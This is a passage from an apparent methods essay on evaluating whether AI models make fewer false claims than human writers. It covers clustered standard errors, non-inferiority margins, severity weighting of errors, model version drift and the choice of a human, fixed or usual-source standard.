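or 1.45 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval from about −1.4 to 4.2 points. Ignoring the clustering would have given −0.4 to 3.2. After correction for judge error, the gap is 2 points, with an interval from about −2.1 to 6.1. Even this is too narrow if the researchers only estimated the judges' error rates, because it treats those rates as known.

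The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. At 0.3, the design effect is 5.2 and the interval for the observed gap runs from −2.8 to 5.6. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without clustering on real tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large, which implies a design effect of about 9. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 10% larger. Researchers should therefore estimate the clustering from their own data, using the formula Miller recommends:

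$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2=\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s)$$

Here $s_{ic}$ is 1 if judges mark claim $i$ in text $c$ false and 0 otherwise, $\bar s$ is the average over all $n$ claims, and SE is the ordinary standard error. The sum is large when false claims tend to occur together.

Adding texts helps more than lengthening them. Doubling the claims per text to 30 would make each side's claims equivalent to 769 independent ones, while doubling the number of texts would make them equivalent to 1,250. Having the model and the people answer the same questions also helps, because some questions are hard for both. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question. If the model's and the people's scores on the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the observed gap would shrink to about −0.6 to 3.4. For an 80%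 chance of detecting a gap of 1.4 points, researchers would still need about 420 questions with this paired design, or 840 texts per side without it.

In small studies, the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With small sets of clustered questions, intervals adjusted for clustering also contained it less than 95% of the time. If judges find no errors in a fact-checker's 45 claims, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent questions, gives an error rate between 0 and about 8%. For clustered data they prefer Bayesian methods.

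For statistics that aren't simple averages, such as F1, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a way to calculate a confidence interval while keeping clusters together. For explanations, this means repeatedly sampling whole texts with replacement, recalculating the statistic for each sample, and taking the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Software now automates much of this; the *evalci* library (2026), for example, calculates intervals and runs significance tests from a table with one row per item.

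### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

The corrected interval, −2.1 to 6.1, includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But it also includes 6 points. The data are compatible with a model slightly more accurate than people and with one that makes four times as many false claims, so it would be wrong to call the model and people equally accurate. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains that a result can be non-significant simply because the study was too small.

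Medical researchers often make the mistake of claiming that treatments are equivalent because a test found no significant difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated whether treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. Researchers made this mistake in 59 of them (67%).

A non-significant difference between a model and human writers doesn't show that they are equally accurate. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, had DeepSeek-V4-pro write informed-consent texts for 70 patients and compared them with texts by the patients' physicians. Reviewers found inaccuracies in seven of the model's texts and five of the physicians', a non-significant difference. The published figures imply an interval for this difference from about 7 percentage points in the model's favour to 13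 against it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't choose the sample size to establish equivalence.

A non-inferiority test asks whether the model is worse by more than some tolerable amount. Researchers fix this amount, the margin $\Delta$, before they see the results. With $p_M$ and $p_H$ as the true false-claim rates of the model and people, the hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ p_M-p_H\ge\Delta \qquad\qquad H_1:\ p_M-p_H<\Delta$$

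The model passes if the upper end of the 95% interval for the gap is below the margin. The table shows how to read several possible intervals for a margin of 3 points.

| 95% interval for the corrected gap, in points | Is the model less accurate? | Is the gap below 3 points? |
|---|---|---|
| −2.1 to 6.1 | Not shown | Not shown |
| −1.0 to 1.5 | Not shown | Yes |
| 1.4 to 2.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 to 4.5 | Yes | Not shown |
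| 3.4 to 6.0 | Yes | No |

The result in the example is inconclusive. With 4,000 texts per side and the same rates, the interval would be about 1.4 to 2.6, and the model would be both non-inferior and demonstrably less accurate than people. Both can be true because "non-inferior", a slightly misleading name, means only that the shortfall is smaller than the margin. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes the same combination for drugs.

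So the margin has to be defensible. Axelsson suggests a consistency check rather than a rule of thumb. If researchers would celebrate a difference as an improvement, they can't call it negligible when it is a shortfall. A common guideline in medicine limits the margin to half of the established treatment's proven advantage over a placebo. For explanations, unchecked text could serve as the placebo. If fact-checkers' advantage over unchecked text was 4 to 8 points in earlier studies, the margin could be at most 2 points, half of the lower figure.

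Margins from other fields don't transfer to factual accuracy. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia, in which lower doses passed with a margin of 8 points. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. If 2% of human writers' claims are false, a model with nearly 10% false claims could pass with the same margin.

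Setting the margin after seeing the data defeats its purpose, because anyone who has seen an upper limit of 6.1 can choose a margin of 7 and declare the model non-inferior. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions inside language models, a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the main results were in. All five intervals fell within it, and the paper rightly calls the finding exploratory. McCaslin and colleagues similarly want reports on dangerous capabilities to state which results would have changed the conclusion, and whether the evaluators had registered this in advance.

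Poor judges make a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If they caught only 30% of false claims and still passed 95% of true ones, a true gap of 2 points would appear as 0.5. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. Researchers should therefore compare the margin with the gap corrected for the judges' errors. They could also add a third set of texts with planted errors, much as a drug trial might include a placebo, to check that the judges notice a known difference.

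Whether a model passes can also depend on how its predictions are scored. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a ChatGPT model and two intensive care specialists predicted which patients would develop a complication after bleeding around the brain. The model was non-inferior to the specialists in all three phases of the illness. But when the researchers reduced its probabilities to the four categories the specialists had used, they could no longer show non-inferiority in the first phase.

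### Fewer but graver errors

The false-claim rate treats a wrong date and a wrong dose alike. Weighting errors by severity can reverse a comparison. Take a model with 15 false claims per 1,000, five of them serious, and people with 20, one of them serious. If a minor error counts as 1 and a serious one as $w$, the totals are

$$\text{model: } 10+5w \qquad\qquad \text{people: } 19+w$$

The model does better than the human fact-checkers if the weight $w$ is below 2.25 and worse above it. At $w=10$, the model's total is 60 and the human total is 29. A reader who knows both counts can work out where the ranking changes, whatever weight the researchers chose.

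One reasonable way to weight errors is by the harm they could do. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 by its potential to harm the patient if nobody corrected it. The metrics in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* capture a claim's importance to the question, which can differ from its potential for harm. For example, a wrong dose in a side remark could seriously harm a patient even if the remark matters little to the answer.

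*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) looks for models that have the same error rate but differ in how severe their errors are, on a scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of the test's questions. According to the fitted curves, each extra point of severity cut the number of errors at least that severe by a factor of 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral, so more of DeepSeek's errors were grave. The general idea is convincing, but the measurements are fragile. Merging the scale's nine levels into five almost completely changed the ranking of models. Human scores gave 85 pairs of models that differ in severity but not in error rate, while AI judges' scores gave 31. The human scores covered only about 35 answers for each of 15 models.

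AI judges may also weigh errors differently from people. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people's ratings were about 20 points lower for a wrong colour than for the baseline error type, while GPT-4o's ratings were nearly the same for both.

Two comparisons in Chinese hospitals show why different kinds of mistakes should be counted separately. Xie and colleagues found invented content, mostly plausible guesses presented as facts about the patient, in 27.1% of the model's texts and none of the physicians'. The physicians left something out more often (20.0% compared with 8.6%), though this difference could be due to chance. Evaluators still gave the model's texts higher overall scores, largely because those texts covered risks, benefits and alternatives more fully.

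Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, found nearly the opposite pattern in records of patients with acute poisoning. The models' records had more errors than the physicians' (2.3 to 2.6 per record, compared with 1.4), mainly because the models omitted more. Invented content was about equally common in both. Evaluators judged that errors could cause permanent harm or worse in eight of DeepSeek's 256 records, five of GPT-5.1's and two of the physicians'. Counts that small could easily differ by chance. It would take about 1,500 records from each source to distinguish GPT-5.1's rate of 2% from the physicians' 0.8%.

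*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) also distinguishes falsehoods that a model repeats however the question is worded from errors that appear in only some of its answers. Asking again may expose the second kind, but a reader who checks a persistent falsehood that way will only become more confident in it.

### The version behind the score

By the time readers see a result, the model is often out of date. Xie and colleagues finished testing on 1 June 2026 and published in November. Zhu and colleagues published results in June 2026 for model versions from November 2025. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to give the exact model version and the safeguards and tools that were active, because any of these can change the score.

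Small losses can also add up when each new version is compared only with the last one, a problem Axelsson describes for medical treatments. If the first version may be up to 1 point worse than people, and each later version up to 1 point worse than the one before, the third can be 3 points worse than people even though every version passed its test. Each version therefore needs to be compared directly with people.

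### Three conclusions that need more evidence

A model that falls short of people may still be fit for a particular use, depending on how much harm its errors do, whether somebody corrects them, and what happens if there is no model. Xie and colleagues recommend using models for drafts that physicians then verify. That seems sensible, but they didn't test how safe the corrected documents would be or how long the corrections would take. A better test would compare documents that physicians write alone with drafts that they correct, counting both serious errors and the minutes physicians spend. Likewise, a model that matches people may be unfit for a use in which people also make too many mistakes.

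People who write more accurately than a model may not be able to oversee it reliably, because writing and checking are different skills. If reviewers as accurate as the judges in the example deleted every claim they flagged, 1.1% of the model's remaining claims would be false, compared with 2% of the human writers' claims. But the reviewers would also delete 48 true claims in every 1,000. If tired or hurried reviewers caught only 40% of the false claims, 2.6% of the remaining claims would be false, which is still worse than the human writers' rate. Researchers can't tell from the human writers' error rate which of these will happen. They have to test reviewers on the model's real errors, with a normal workload and the model's persuasive explanations in front of them.

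One result also doesn't show that the gap will persist. The share of incorrect claims fell by 65% between OpenAI's o3 and gpt-5-thinking, and a fall of that size would take the model in the example from 4% to 1.4%, below the human rate. But newer versions aren't always more accurate, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Forecasting the gap requires testing several successive versions with the same judges and comparable new questions. It also requires new human texts, since people's accuracy may change as they start to use AI themselves. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to predict how performance will change over the next three to six months, which would at least let readers check the forecasts later.

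### People, a fixed limit or the usual source

All of this assumes that human performance is the right standard, which is disputed. The argument for it is that people do the work now, so their error rate shows what is achievable. McCaslin and colleagues add that human performance is a more stable reference point than the latest models. One objection is that a false claim does the same damage whoever wrote it. A popular model can also repeat one mistake to millions of readers, whereas fact-checkers won't all make the same mistakes.

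Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that contests between a model and a person steer developers towards replacing people. They would rather measure how well people and AI work together. They respond to the complaint that this is slow and expensive by suggesting that researchers could share platforms, use simulated people for early tests and save real participants for systems close to release. They concede that simulated people probably show too little fatigue and bias, which would be a serious flaw in a test of oversight. Their proposal suits a newsroom where an editor corrects every draft better than it suits a chatbot, because most of a chatbot's readers use the answer without correcting it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves also want to keep tests of models working alone.

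The alternative to comparing the model with people is a fixed limit, such as no more than 1% false claims and no more than one serious error in 10,000. This protects readers even where people do badly. The usual objections are that any such number is arbitrary and that a limit no human writer could meet might deprive readers of useful explanations. Applying a fixed limit also requires much better measurement than a comparison does, because a small mistake about the judges' specificity distorts the model's corrected rate much more than it distorts the gap between the model and people. This is a reason to invest in measurement, but it doesn't justify tolerating serious errors because people make them too.

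Readers may care most about whether the model beats the source they would otherwise use. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, clinicians' answers to written cases from Kenya scored 2.86 out of 5 for following medical guidelines, while the models' scored 4.25 to 4.72. A patient with no access to a specialist could still be better off with a model that falls short of specialists. But written cases may understate how well clinicians do with a patient in the room, and a model can beat a poor source without being good. Similarly, the FDA notes that two drugs may perform alike because neither works. The source people usually use can also change, for example if they stop seeing a doctor because the chatbot is quicker.

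The same model can meet one of these standards and fail another. A model with a false-claim rate of 4% would do worse than fact-checkers at 2%, exceed a limit of 3% and do better than a usual source at 8%. A publisher deciding whether to replace its fact-checkers needs the comparison with them, while a reader with no fact-checker to ask needs the comparison with the usual source. EMA considers a trial with the new drug, an established one and a placebo scientifically ideal, although giving patients a placebo is often unethical. Tests of explanations rarely face that obstacle, so researchers could score the model, fact-checkers and the usual source in the same study and set a limit on serious errors in advance.
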